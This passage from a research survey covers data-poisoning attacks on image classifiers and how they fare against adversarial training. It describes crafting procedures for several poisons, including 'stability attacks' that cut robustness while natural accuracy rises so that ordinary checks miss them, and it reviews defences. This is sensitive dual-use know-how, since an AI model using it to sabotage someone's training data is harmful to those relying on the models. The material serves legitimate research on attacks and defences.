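$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_i\ \min_{\|\delta^u_i\|\le\rho_u}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\ \max_{\|\delta^a_i\|\le\rho_a}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(t(x_i+\delta^u_i)+\delta^a_i),y_i\big).$$

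Here δᵘ is the poison, with budget ρ_u, and δᵃ is the perturbation that adversarial training will add. The poisoner does not know the victim's defence budget, so ρ_a is a guess. The transformation t is a random crop or flip of the kind that trainers normally use. For each batch of CIFAR-10 images, the procedure is as follows:

1. Apply five random transformations to the poisoned images, and run ten PGD steps on each version to find the perturbation that most raises the loss.
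2. Average the five resulting gradients and move the poison in the direction that lowers the loss.
3. Repeat these two steps ten times.
4. Transform and attack the poisoned images once more, and update the crafting model on the result.

Crafting the poison for one batch takes 10 × 5 × 11 = 550 gradient computations. The noise for CIFAR-10 took 22.6 hours to craft, compared with 0.4 hours for ordinary error-minimizing noise.

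The table gives a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images after training on noise with a budget of 8/255.

| Defence budget | Clean data (%) | Noise crafted against 2/255 (%) | Noise crafted against 4/255 (%) | Crafted against 4/255 without transformations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.66 | 20.60 | 27.09 | 18.55 |
| 2/255 | 92.37 | 25.41 | 30.69 | 91.76 |
| 4/255 | 89.51 | 75.14 | 48.16 | 89.41 |

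With a defence budget of 4/255, this noise lowered accuracy by 41 points, while none of the older poisons in the same paper lowered it by more than 1.5. At the same budget, the noise also lowered accuracy on harder datasets, from 64.50% to 27.10% on CIFAR-100 and from 66.62% to 41.66% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

A poisoner who underestimates the victim's adversarial training radius loses much of the effect. Noise crafted against a radius of 2/255 left the victim with 75.14% accuracy when it trained at 4/255. Overestimating the radius weakens the poison less, and Fu and colleagues suggest crafting against a radius of half the poison budget.

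Without the random transformations, the noise had almost no effect on adversarially trained networks and was weaker than ordinary error-minimizing noise at 2/255. Fu and colleagues say that small changes such as crops are enough to break it. But the noise still lowered accuracy to 18.55% in their standard training, which used the same crops, so the weakness seems to come from the combination of crops and attacks.

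### Why the poison budget has to be larger

Fu and colleagues' own inequality shows the limit of this approach. If the poison budget is no larger than the defence budget, then for any fixed model

$$\min_{\|\delta^u\|\le\rho_u}\ \max_{\|\delta^a\|\le\rho_a}\ \ell(f(x+\delta^u+\delta^a),y)\ \ge\ \ell(f(x),y).$$

The attack can cancel any poison δᵘ by choosing δᵃ = −δᵘ, which restores the clean image. The worst-case loss is therefore at least the loss on the clean image. If the model cannot yet classify that image, the training loss stays high and the model keeps learning. This is the argument behind the risk bound, applied to one image.

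If the poison budget is larger than the budget of the attack used in adversarial training, that attack can't undo the whole perturbation. For example, if the poison moves a pixel value by 8 and the attack moves it back by 4, half of the change remains. The planted pattern is then robust under a budget of 4/255 but not under 8/255.

The inequality limits how far a poison can lower the training loss but not how far it can raise the loss, so a harmful poison may still be possible at equal budgets.

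A re-test in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* shows that the protection from robust error-minimizing noise disappears quickly as the defence budget grows. With the poison at 8/255, accuracy was 39.45% at a defence budget of 4/255, 81.91% at 6/255 and 85.99% at 8/255. Training on clean data gave 85.10% at 8/255, so the noise did not reduce accuracy when the two budgets were equal.

The poisoner can regain the advantage by making larger changes. When Fu and colleagues doubled both budgets, to 16/255 for the poison and 8/255 for the defence, accuracy was 36.37%, compared with 84.79% on clean data. Ordinary error-minimizing noise reduced accuracy to 64.71% in the same test, so part of the damage comes from the larger budget alone, and crafting the noise against an attack accounts for the other 28 points.

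### Leaving the attack out of the noise step

Fu and colleagues attack the images twice, once while computing the noise and once while updating the crafting model. In *Stable Unlearnable Example* (2023), Liu, Xu and colleagues removed each attack in turn, with a poison budget of 8/255 and a defence budget of 4/255.

| Perturbation while computing the noise | Perturbation while updating the crafting model | Victim's accuracy (%) | Crafting time (hours) |
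|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Attack | 46.72 | 22 |
| Attack | None | 88.28 | 15 |
| None | Attack | 37.90 | 6 |
| Random | Attack | 30.26 | 6 |

The model used to craft the poison must be adversarially trained, but adversarially perturbing the images while optimizing the noise makes the poison weaker and slower to produce. Liu and colleagues suggest that the poison is weaker because the noise overfits to worst-case perturbations, which are too similar to one another. Their method, stable error-minimizing noise, uses random perturbations in that step instead. In their main comparison, it reduced accuracy to 31.92%, compared with 48.16% for Fu and colleagues' noise.

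They also report that, during crafting, the poison's strength rises with the robustness of the crafting model and falls with the robustness of the noise. Both quantities change as crafting proceeds, so these correlations are weaker evidence than the table.

The advantage of random perturbations over none is less certain. When Liu and colleagues varied the size of the random perturbations, accuracy at a defence budget of 4/255 was 35.63% with a size of 2/255, 62.09% with 3/255 and 31.92% with 4/255. Size alone is unlikely to cause such a jump, so the results probably vary a lot between runs, and a difference of eight points could be partly chance.

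Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Re-thinking Data Availability Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, arrived at a similar design. They compute the noise without an attack, then adversarially train the crafting model on the poisoned images. They also add a penalty based on the model's predictions for the clean image:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(f_\theta(x)[k]-\frac{1}{K}\Big)^2,$$

where K is the number of classes and f(x)[k] is the probability given to class k. The penalty is zero when the model gives every class the same probability. The poisoner wants a victim that can only guess on clean images, and the penalty makes the crafting model resemble that victim. Fang and colleagues observed that Fu and colleagues' crafting model still learned a substantial amount about clean images.

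With a poison budget of 8/255, Fang and colleagues' noise left a ResNet-18 at 15.38% accuracy for a defence budget of 2/255 and 23.12% for 4/255. They attribute the improvement partly to using a robust crafting model and describe Fu and colleagues' model as non-robust, but Fu and colleagues' algorithm also updates its model on attacked images. An ablation by Liu and colleagues suggests another reason for the improvement, that Fang and colleagues leave the attack out of the noise step.

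### The DenseNet-121 exception

These poisons work poorly on some architectures. Fu and colleagues crafted noise on a ResNet-18 and tested it on five networks at a defence budget of 4/255. Four of the networks reached between 40.65% and 65.23% accuracy, but a DenseNet-121 reached 81.48%, close to its 83.27% on clean data. The DenseNet also reached 77.85% on stable error-minimizing noise and 72.42% on Fang and colleagues' noise.

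DenseNet-121 is vulnerable to this kind of poisoning, but noise crafted on a ResNet-18 transfers badly to it. When Fang and colleagues used a DenseNet-121 as the crafting model, Fu and colleagues' method lowered a DenseNet victim's accuracy to 60.51%, and Fang and colleagues' own method lowered it to 58.66%. These results make it unlikely that the cause lies in the architecture itself, which Fu and colleagues suggest as a possibility because DenseNet-121 gains less from adversarial training than the other networks even on clean data.

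The noise is weaker when it is crafted on a different architecture from the model trained on it. A ResNet-18 trained with Fang and colleagues' noise reached 58.77% accuracy when they crafted the noise on a DenseNet, compared with 23.12% when they crafted it on another ResNet-18. Stable error-minimizing noise had almost no effect on a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100, which reached 57.11% with the noise and 57.14% on clean data.

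### Inducing noise

Wang, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*, started from the non-robust-feature explanation. If adversarial training discards non-robust features, a poison must contain robust features to survive it, and those should come from an adversarially trained crafting model. Fowl and colleagues had found that such a model produces a very weak poison when perturbations are limited to 8/255, because it is hard to change robust features with perturbations that small. Wang and colleagues allowed 32/255, about an eighth of the full brightness range.

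At that budget, adversarial poisons crafted on a standard model were almost useless against adversarial training. Poisons crafted on an adversarially trained model lowered the victim's robust accuracy from about 50% to about 30%, but only when they moved every image of a class towards the same other class. Choosing a target class separately for each image, whether at random or by how easily the model confused the target with the original class, had little effect.

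The full method trains the crafting model along with the noise. It moves each image towards its target class, then adversarially trains the model to assign the perturbed images to those targets. It repeats these steps until the model assigns 99% of the images to their targets, which takes less than one epoch. As in class-targeted adversarial poisoning, the victim receives the images with their original labels.

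A ResNet-18 trained with a defence budget of 8/255 had 56.52% natural accuracy, compared with 85.14% on clean data. (Its robust accuracy fell almost to zero.) Two other versions of adversarial training, TRADES and MART, gave almost the same natural accuracy. But the damage disappears as the defence budget approaches the poison budget:

| Defence budget | Clean data (%) | Inducing noise at 32/255 (%) |
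|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 90.17 | 22.16 |
| 8/255 | 85.14 | 56.52 |
| 16/255 | 67.94 | 67.36 |
| 32/255 | 34.50 | 32.53 |

A defence budget half the size of the poison budget was enough to remove almost all of the accuracy loss, as with many older poisons. But larger defence budgets reduce accuracy on clean data, which is 17 points lower at 16/255 than at 8/255.

The network's training accuracy also points to a budget mismatch. At 8/255, its robust accuracy on the poisoned training images was over 95%, compared with about 70% when it was trained on clean images. It had learned an easy pattern that held throughout the region around each poisoned image. According to the risk bound, such a network would also do well on the clean originals if they lay within those regions.

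Robust features explain only part of the effect. When Wang and colleagues used standard training for the crafting model, the noise still lowered natural accuracy by about 16 points, compared with 29 points for the full method.

### Entangled features

The attack in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* is designed to make images from different classes share features, so that those features are less useful for telling the classes apart. It does not rely on a larger poison budget. The published code starts with a reference model, adversarially trained at 4/255 by default, and averages the model's features over the images in each class to get that class's centroid.

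The poisoner then perturbs each image within 8/255 in one of two ways. If g(x) is the feature vector of image x, y its class and μ the centroids, the "push" version moves the image as far as possible from its own class's centroid:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \|g(x+\delta)-\mu_y\|.$$

The "pull" version moves it towards the nearest centroid of another class, y′:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \|g(x+\delta)-\mu_{y'}\|.$$

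With a standard reference model, the attack would mostly mix up non-robust features, which an adversarially trained victim ignores anyway.

With poison and defence budgets both at 8/255, the attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 13.31 points, about seven times as much as existing methods. The paper equates this with discarding 83% of the training data, meaning that adversarial training on all 50,000 poisoned images would give about the same accuracy as on 8,500 clean ones. Other experiments make the comparison plausible. When Fu and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 at 8/255 on a random fifth of the clean images, accuracy fell by 11.6 points, and Wang and colleagues measured a fall of 11.2.

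The paper reports that the attack also works with larger defence budgets, on unfamiliar architectures and against ensemble and adaptive defences. Later measurements of its strength differ. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* measured an accuracy loss of 9.4 points when the attack and defence budgets were equal, and 10.6 to 11.8 points when the defence budget was smaller. Fang and colleagues found no effect for defence budgets up to 4/255. At 4/255, their network reached 89.52% accuracy when trained on the poisoned data and 89.51% when trained on clean data, while *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* reports 77.95% and 89.77%.

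Fang and colleagues argue that noise based only on features can't protect data from ordinary classification training. Two other groups measured losses that count against this as a general claim, but nobody has explained the discrepancy. The most obvious possible explanation is that the groups crafted their poisons differently.

### Why entangled features are compatible with the risk bound

A 13-point drop in accuracy raises the error rate to roughly 28%. This would break the bound only if the network's adversarial error on the poisoned data were below 28%, which is rare on CIFAR-10 even without a poison.

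The Gaussian model used earlier shows how such a loss can arise. If both budgets are 0.02 and the means of the 10,000 weak coordinates are raised from 0.01 to 0.03, these coordinates become robust features, because a shift of 0.02 can't reverse the sign of their means. Adversarial training on clean data shrinks the means to 0.01, but the classifier still uses the coordinates and is 99.8% accurate.

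The poisoner moves every coordinate by 0.02 towards the opposite class, which lowers the weak means to 0.01, though they keep the correct sign. Adversarial training then subtracts up to another 0.02, which brings them to zero, so the classifier has to rely on the strong coordinate alone. Its accuracy on clean data falls to 84.1%, and its adversarial accuracy on the poisoned data is 83.1%, so the bound holds.

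In this model the poison hardly affects standard training, which still gives 99.8% accuracy, because the weakened coordinates remain informative until the defence erases them. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* found a similar pattern in its re-test, where entangled features left a standard network at 91.96% accuracy, 2.5 points below training on clean data. The original paper proposes a hybrid attack to harm both standard and adversarial training.

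The poison therefore harms adversarial training differently from error-minimizing noise or inducing noise. It weakens the image features that a robust network would use, rather than adding an easy pattern to learn in their place. Adversarial training then removes what is left of some of those features.

### Budget mismatch or damage to robust features

A test at equal budgets can separate the two explanations, since a pattern that survives only because the defence is weaker should then stop working. The table's equal-budget results come from *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, except those for inducing noise, which are Wang and colleagues' own. Each cell gives accuracy on the poison, then accuracy on clean data with the same defence.

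| Poison | Poison budget larger than defence budget (%) | Equal budgets (%) | Likely source of the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust error-minimizing noise | 48.16 / 89.51 (8 against 4) | 85.99 / 85.10 | Budget mismatch |
| Stable error-minimizing noise | 31.92 / 89.51 (8 against 4) | 85.99 / 85.10 | Budget mismatch |
| Fang and colleagues' noise | 23.12 / 89.51 (8 against 4) | – | Probably budget mismatch |
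| Inducing noise | 56.52 / 85.14 (32 against 8) | 32.53 / 34.50 | Budget mismatch |
| Entangled features | 77.95 / 89.77 (8 against 4) | 75.72 / 85.10 | Weaker robust features |
| Mutual-information poison | 31.79 / 89.77 (8 against 4) | 70.56 / 85.10 | Mostly mismatch, with a further cause |

The first two poisons need a larger budget than the defence, but a larger budget is not enough. Ordinary error-minimizing noise does almost no harm with the same advantage, a poison budget of 8 against a defence budget of 4. The crafting method also has to produce a pattern that uses the remaining budget well. Fang and colleagues likewise say that the poison budget should exceed the defence budget, and their noise probably belongs with the first two poisons, since it also works by lowering the loss.

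The last row shows the poison described earlier that makes the features within each class more alike. Of the ten poisons in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, stable error-minimizing noise was slightly stronger at a defence budget of 4/255, but this poison had the strongest effect when the poison and defence budgets were equal. Its effect fell from 42 points at 6/255 to 14.5 at 8/255, so most of the damage at 6/255 depends on the mismatch between the budgets, but the remaining 14.5 points can't be due to it.

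The source of that remainder is unclear. The poisoner crafts the noise without adversarial training, so the features involved are not necessarily robust. Researchers could help settle the question by measuring whether the poison weakens the features that an adversarially trained model uses.

### Combining or replacing adversarial training

A trainer can blur the images before adversarial training. Fu and colleagues tried this on their own noise, with a poison budget of 16/255 and a defence budget of 8/255. Averaging each pixel with its neighbours in a 3-by-3 window raised accuracy from 36.37% to 68.70%, six points below the accuracy with clean images blurred the same way. With a defence budget of 4/255, the same filter gave 40.32%, half the accuracy with clean images. Blurring seems to weaken the noise enough for adversarial training with the larger defence budget to remove the rest.

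Poisons that resist adversarial training also resist some other defences. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, strong augmentation with UEraser restored accuracy to 91.41% on ordinary error-minimizing noise, but only to about 70% on the robust and stable versions and 67.14% on the mutual-information poison. Orthogonal projection reached 71.70% on the ordinary noise and no more than 30% on the other three, which is consistent with those three having patterns that are harder for a linear classifier to isolate.

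These poisons' resistance to adversarial training does not carry over to compression, which restored accuracy to more than 80% on all of them. D-VAE, an autoencoder that purifies images, did better still, reaching between 84.86% and 88.55% on the robust, stable and mutual-information poisons. Neither method requires the trainer to guess the poison budget.

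## Poisons that remove robustness while accuracy stays high

When the poison and defence budgets are equal, robust error-minimizing noise does not lower an adversarially trained network's natural accuracy. But many people use adversarial training to make a network withstand attacks, and natural accuracy doesn't measure whether it does. A poison could lower robust accuracy while natural accuracy stays the same or rises.

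In their 2022 paper, Tao and colleagues call a poison with this aim a stability attack. The poisoner tries to solve

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\xi\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(F(x+\xi;\theta(\delta)),y)\Big],$$

where θ(δ) are the weights that the victim obtains by training on the poisoned images. An ordinary availability poison raises the loss on clean test images, whereas this one raises the loss at the worst point within ε of each image. The attack matters mainly for adversarially trained networks, because standard training leaves almost no robustness to destroy. Every network to which Tao and colleagues gave standard training, including the one trained on clean data, scored 0% under PGD with 20 steps.

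### How strengthening every feature cancels adversarial training

In the Gaussian model used earlier, adversarial training on strengthened data restored the best possible natural accuracy. But the classifier that achieves this accuracy relies on the weak coordinates, which a small perturbation can reverse, so its robust accuracy is poor.

For the class y = +1, the poisoner raises the strong coordinate's mean of 1 and each of the d weak coordinates' means of η by ε. Adversarial training with budget ε then subtracts ε from each:

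$$1\ \to\ 1+\epsilon\ \to\ 1,\qquad\qquad \eta\ \to\ \eta+\epsilon\ \to\ \eta.$$

The trainer solves the same problem as in standard training on clean data, so the best linear classifier is the same. It gives the strong coordinate a weight of 1 and each weak coordinate a weight of η. Adversarial training on clean data with ε larger than η would instead produce a classifier that uses only the strong coordinate.

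Suppose η = 0.01, d = 30,000, ε = 0.02 and the noise has standard deviation σ = 1/3. The non-robust classifier's weight vector has length √(1 + dη²) = 2. On clean data, the strong coordinate contributes 1 to the average weighted sum and the weak ones together contribute dη² = 3, so accuracy is Φ(4/(2σ)) = Φ(6), or more than 99.99%. An attacker can move each weak mean from 0.01 to −0.01, which changes their combined contribution from 3 to −3. The average sum becomes −2 and accuracy falls to Φ(−3), or about 0.1%. Moving the strong coordinate too lowers accuracy very slightly more.

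The classifier that uses only the strong coordinate has a natural accuracy of Φ(3), or 99.9%. An attacker can lower that coordinate's mean only from 1 to 0.98, which leaves a robust accuracy of Φ(2.94), or 99.8%. The two classifiers are almost equally accurate on clean data, but their robust accuracies differ by nearly 100 points.

Adversarial poisoning fails as a stability attack in this model because adversarial training still produces the classifier that uses only the strong coordinate. Tao and colleagues prove this for any ε between η/2 and 1/2.

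### Why a larger defence budget helps

A defence budget of ε + η is enough to remove the strengthened weak coordinates, since subtracting it from their mean of η + ε leaves zero. The strong coordinate still has a mean of 1 − η. Tao and colleagues prove that with any smaller budget the classifier still gives weight to every weak coordinate, but a little weight may do little harm. The same numbers give the following results:

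| Defence budget | Natural accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy against changes of 0.02 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | above 99.99 | 0.1 |
| 0.025 | above 99.99 | 11.6 |
| 0.028 | above 99.99 | 85.6 |
| 0.030 | 99.9 | 99.8 |

For other data and other poisons, the required budget is unknown, but 2ε always suffices in a limited sense. A clean image lies within ε of its poisoned copy, and a test-time attacker can move it by another ε. Every point the attacker can reach therefore lies within 2ε of the poisoned copy. Taking the highest loss over each region and averaging gives

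$$\mathcal{R}^{\epsilon}_{\mathrm{adv}}(f,\mathcal{D})\ \le\ \mathcal{R}^{2\epsilon}_{\mathrm{adv}}(f,\hat{\mathcal{D}}),$$

which extends the natural-risk bound to attacked test images.

The inequality guarantees robustness only if the trainer can make the right-hand side small, which is hard on CIFAR-10 even without a poison. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, adversarially trained a network on clean data with a budget of 16/255 and measured a robust accuracy of 32.68% at that budget. If a network did equally well on data with a poison budget of 8/255, the inequality would guarantee a robust accuracy of only about a third at 8/255.

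A larger budget can also make the classifier discard features that were robust enough to keep, especially if the poisoner has weakened them, as with entangled features.

### Crafting the poison

Hypocritical perturbations were first used to make a bad model look accurate. In *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with mostly wrong labels. The model classified 9.8% of clean test images correctly. After PGD moved the test images by at most 8/255 towards their correct labels, it classified all of them correctly. Someone who tampered with test data this way could hide a model's mistakes until it was in use.

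The stability attack applies the same kind of perturbation to training images. Tao and colleagues adversarially train a ResNet-18 for ten epochs with a budget of 2/255 and then freeze it. For each training image, they take 100 PGD steps that lower this model's loss on the correct label, limiting the total change to 8/255.

A slightly robust crafting model was chosen because the non-robust classifier in the Gaussian model is itself slightly robust. Shifts smaller than η cannot reverse its weak coordinates. Of the crafting budgets tested, 2/255 lowered the victim's robust accuracy most. A standard model probably also relies on features so brittle that strengthening them does little to an adversarially trained victim, while a very robust model would not use the features that the poisoner wants to strengthen.

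Fowl and colleagues found that poisons crafted with adversarially trained models are weak. But they crafted these poisons to raise the model's loss, and they measured natural accuracy after standard training.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Tao and colleagues trained ResNet-18 victims with poison and defence budgets of 8/255. They measured robust accuracy with several attacks, including AutoAttack, which combines different attacks and is harder to withstand than PGD alone. They averaged the figures over three runs.

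| Training data | Natural accuracy (%) | Accuracy under 20-step PGD (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.17 | 50.63 | 46.99 |
| Auto-encoder noise | 81.25 | 48.25 | 44.79 |
| Error-minimizing noise | 83.67 | 50.74 | 47.25 |
| Neural tangent attack | 82.99 | 49.17 | 45.36 |
| Adversarial poison | 77.35 | 49.95 | 46.13 |
| Hypocritical perturbations | 88.07 | 37.61 | 35.44 |
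| Hypocritical perturbations, crafted with random transformations | 87.60 | 34.89 | 32.79 |
| Robust error-minimizing noise | 85.63 | 35.40 | 33.09 |

Hypocritical perturbations raised natural accuracy by nearly 6 points and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 11.5 points. The four older poisons barely affected robustness. Like hypocritical perturbations, ordinary error-minimizing noise lowers the loss on the correct label, but it left robust accuracy unchanged. This fits the earlier evidence that this noise mostly adds an artificial pattern, which adversarial training at an equal budget can remove.

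Robust error-minimizing noise is a strong stability attack, although Fu and colleagues designed it to lower natural accuracy. Tao and colleagues consider their own method more effective because it gives a lower AutoAttack score, but the 0.3-point difference is about as large as the variation between runs, and the robust noise did more damage under a one-step attack. Their method is clearly faster, taking 36 minutes to craft the poison, while the robust noise takes more than 22 hours.

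Zhang and colleagues tested robust error-minimizing noise with a range of defence budgets. Each robust accuracy in the table was measured under test-time changes as large as that row's defence budget, so different rows are not directly comparable.

| Defence budget | Natural accuracy: clean data (%) | Natural accuracy: poisoned data (%) | Robust accuracy: clean data (%) | Robust accuracy: poisoned data (%) |
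|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 88.78 | 51.42 | 67.22 | 31.93 |
| 8/255 | 81.45 | 83.68 | 50.47 | 37.92 |
| 12/255 | 72.26 | 74.08 | 40.03 | 36.97 |
| 16/255 | 62.01 | 63.58 | 32.68 | 31.82 |

The same noise, with a budget of 8/255, destroys natural accuracy when the defence budget is 4/255, but destroys only robustness when the defence budget is also 8/255. When the defence budget is 16/255, the noise lowers robust accuracy by less than one point. The effect at equal budgets was much smaller on CIFAR-100, where robust accuracy fell from 27.95% to 26.55%.

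### Other datasets and networks

Hypocritical perturbations also worked on all three other datasets that Tao and colleagues tried, including Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Both budgets were again 8/255.

| Dataset | Natural accuracy: clean, then poisoned data (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack: clean, then poisoned data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 93.95, 96.06 | 50.50, 35.43 |
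| CIFAR-100 | 56.15, 62.22 | 24.30, 18.74 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 49.34, 55.92 | 18.54, 12.53 |

Adversarial perturbations from the same crafting model reduced robustness less on each dataset. They still did some harm, although the Gaussian model suggests they would do none. On SVHN, they lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by eight points.

Poisons crafted on a ResNet-18 also transferred to five other architectures. On CIFAR-10, each architecture's accuracy under 20-step PGD fell by 12 to 14 points, while its natural accuracy rose by 3 to 10 points. Robust accuracy fell from 49.92% to 37.58% even on DenseNet-121, which resisted several poisons aimed at natural accuracy. This transfer would be expected if the perturbations strengthen features of natural images that many networks can learn.

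### Larger budgets and clean data as defences

On the hypocritical CIFAR-10 data, increasing the defence budget from 8/255 to 14/255 raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 35.44% to 48.63% and lowered natural accuracy from 88.07% to 80.00%. The test-time attack was limited to 8/255 in both cases. The 48.63% is slightly higher than the 46.99% from training on clean data, but the clean-data network was trained with the smaller defence budget, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

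Two other versions of adversarial training, TRADES and MART, worked best at 12/255 and 14/255, and both reached about 48% accuracy under AutoAttack. Tao and colleagues therefore recommend a defence budget of about 1.5 to 1.75 times the poison budget. Adding data augmentation to training at 8/255 helped much less. The best method they tried, Gaussian smoothing, reached 40.07%.

Mixing in clean images weakens the attack quickly. When a fifth of the training images were clean, accuracy under 20-step PGD was 43.66%, seven points below the result for entirely clean data. With two fifths clean, the drop was under four points, and with four fifths clean, it almost disappeared.

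The poisoned images also remain useful for training. A network trained only on a clean tenth of the dataset had 30.65% robust accuracy and 63.90% natural accuracy. Adding the poisoned nine tenths raised these to 41.51% and 87.49%. The poisoning may satisfy a saboteur who wants a network to be less robust than it should be, but it gives little protection to a data owner who wants the images to be useless for training.

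### Testing which features the networks learned

Tao and colleagues checked their explanation with the random-target experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, which trains a new classifier on images perturbed towards random classes and relabelled as those classes. They computed the perturbations with two networks, one adversarially trained on clean CIFAR-10 data and the other on hypocritical data.

The new classifier reached 27.46% accuracy on clean test photographs when trained on perturbations from the clean-trained network, and 56.77% when trained on perturbations from the poisoned network. Compared with the clean-trained network, the poisoned network had evidently learned far more of the small, changeable patterns that predict the classes of natural photographs.

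This is more direct evidence for the non-robust-feature account than a fall in test accuracy, which an artificial shortcut could also cause. If the poisoned network had learned only a pattern absent from natural images, perturbations based on it could not have taught another classifier to recognise clean photographs. The victim's own scores also support this account, because non-robust features are defined as useful on natural images but reversible by small perturbations. Natural accuracy rose, so the additional patterns the victim learned must be useful on natural images, and robust accuracy fell, so small perturbations must be able to reverse many of them.

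The size of the difference is harder to interpret. PGD fools a less robust network more often, so more of the images from the poisoned network would have contained features that matched their new labels. Some visible features may also leak into the perturbations when the targets are random, as Goh found. But leakage is unlikely to explain the difference, because a more robust network should produce more visible features, and the more robust network gave the lower score.

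Adversarial training on hypocritical data may behave like adversarial training on clean data with a smaller budget. The poisoned network's natural accuracy was 88.07%, between the 89.51% and 84.79% that Fu and colleagues obtained on clean data with budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. This explanation is compatible with the feature account, because a smaller defence budget also lets a network keep more of its non-robust features.

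### Why ordinary checks miss the damage

A trainer can detect most availability poisons by testing the network on clean images, unless the attacker also tampers with the test set. A stability attack escapes detection by this test even when the test set is untouched. A trainer who compared networks by natural accuracy alone would choose the one trained on hypocritical data.

Testing robustness on held-out poisoned images doesn't reveal the loss of robustness on clean data. In the Gaussian example, an attacker who starts from a poisoned input can at most return the means to their clean values, so the non-robust classifier has more than 99.99% robust accuracy on new poisoned data. Its robust accuracy on clean data is about 0.1%.

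In a study of generalisation in adversarial training, Wang and colleagues varied the strength of hypocritical perturbations on CIFAR-100. Stronger poisons lowered robust test accuracy but narrowed the gap between robust accuracy on the poisoned training set and on held-out poisoned data. A narrow gap normally suggests that training has gone well. They argue that the poison makes the training distribution easier to classify robustly, which also makes performance on new samples from that distribution more predictable.

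A trainer needs clean, labelled images and a strong attack to measure the loss of robustness. The trainer could also use the clean images to look for warning signs by comparing the accuracy of different training methods. Standard training normally gives higher natural accuracy than adversarial training, but on the hypocritical data it gave lower natural accuracy, which suggests that something is wrong with the data.

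### A later attack on standard training

Standard networks have little robustness, but a poison can still reduce the size of the perturbation needed to fool them. He, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Deferred Poisoning*, try to do this without lowering natural accuracy. They alternate between training a crafting model on clean and poisoned images together and updating the perturbations to solve

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta),y)-\mathrm{tr}(H^{\top}H).$$

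H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Large entries mean the loss curves sharply around the image, so a small change to the input can raise the loss a lot. Computing the whole Hessian is slow, so the method uses only the product of the Hessian with a single vector.

With a poison budget of 3/255, a ResNet-18 kept its 72% accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet but became easier to fool. DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that fools a network, needed an average perturbation of 0.09% of the image's size, down from 0.28%. The poison was easier to notice on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell from 81% to 76% on a ResNet-18 and from 89% to 75% on a VGG-16. The ResNet-18's 81% accuracy before poisoning is far below the usual 94%, so the effect on a well-trained network is uncertain.

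Poisoning only 40% of the CIFAR-10 images hid the attack better than poisoning all of them. The VGG-16 kept 87% accuracy, while the perturbation DeepFool needed to fool it fell from 1.19% to 0.73%. The network trained on fully poisoned data was also more sensitive to random noise than the clean-trained network. Gaussian noise in the test images lowered its accuracy from 75% to 45%, while the clean-trained network's accuracy fell from 89% to 80%.

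Adversarial training helped only slightly. It raised the perturbation needed for a one-step attack from 0.58% to 0.71% of the image's size, compared with 1.86% for a network with standard training on clean data. Training that directly penalises curvature around the inputs raised it to 1.72%, though He and colleagues designed that defence with knowledge of the attack. They did not test which features the poisoned networks had learned, so the loss of robustness could come from natural non-robust features or from a sensitivity that the poison created.

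## Mathematical accounts of unlearnability

Researchers have tried to state mathematically when perturbed data are unlearnable, using four quantities: how well a linear classifier can fit the data, how closely a network's responses to clean and poisoned images are related, the lowest error any classifier could reach, and the accuracy of networks near a reference network. None of the proofs shows that a deep network trained on the perturbed data will fail on clean images.

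### The budget needed for linear separability

Zhu and colleagues analyse random class patterns in which every value is +ε or −ε, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. A linear classifier can use the patterns themselves as its weights. The pattern then adds dε² to the score of the correct class, where d is the number of pixel values. The photograph's own contribution has random signs that mostly cancel, so its typical size is at most ε√d. With N images and C classes, the probability that this classifier fits the whole poisoned dataset is at least

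$$1-NC\left(2e^{-d\epsilon^2/18}+e^{-d/32}\right).$$

For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072, N is 50,000 and C is 10, and the formula is positive only for budgets above about 73/255. At the usual budget of 8/255 it is far below zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Zhu and colleagues found near-separability at that budget by experiment, with the classifier fitting 49,963 of the 50,000 images.

They also derive a minimum budget. Changing every pixel value by up to ε can change the difference between two class scores by at most 2ε‖W‖, where ‖W‖ is the largest sum of absolute weights for any class. Their theorem uses the hinge loss, which reaches zero once the correct class leads every other class by at least 1. If a classifier's average hinge loss is at least μ₁ on clean data and equals K on poisoned data, then

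$$\epsilon\ \ge\ \frac{\mu_1-K}{2(C-1)\|W\|}.$$

The theorem assumes that K + ‖W‖ is at most some μ₂ smaller than μ₁, which gives ε ≥ μ₁/(2μ₂(C−1)). With ten classes, ε must therefore exceed 1/18, or about 14/255. Yet a linear classifier fitted 99.99% of images with error-minimizing noise at 8/255, and 93.15% at 2/255. These results are consistent with the theorem because its minimum applies only to classifiers with small weights, and a classifier with larger weights can use smaller changes. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless describe the theorem as a limit on linear separability in general.

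### Poison budget against defence budget

The same random patterns show how a poison can survive adversarial training. Let s_y be the pattern of signs for class y, p the poison budget and a the defence budget. For an image x of class y, the worst attack leaves the correct class ahead of class k by

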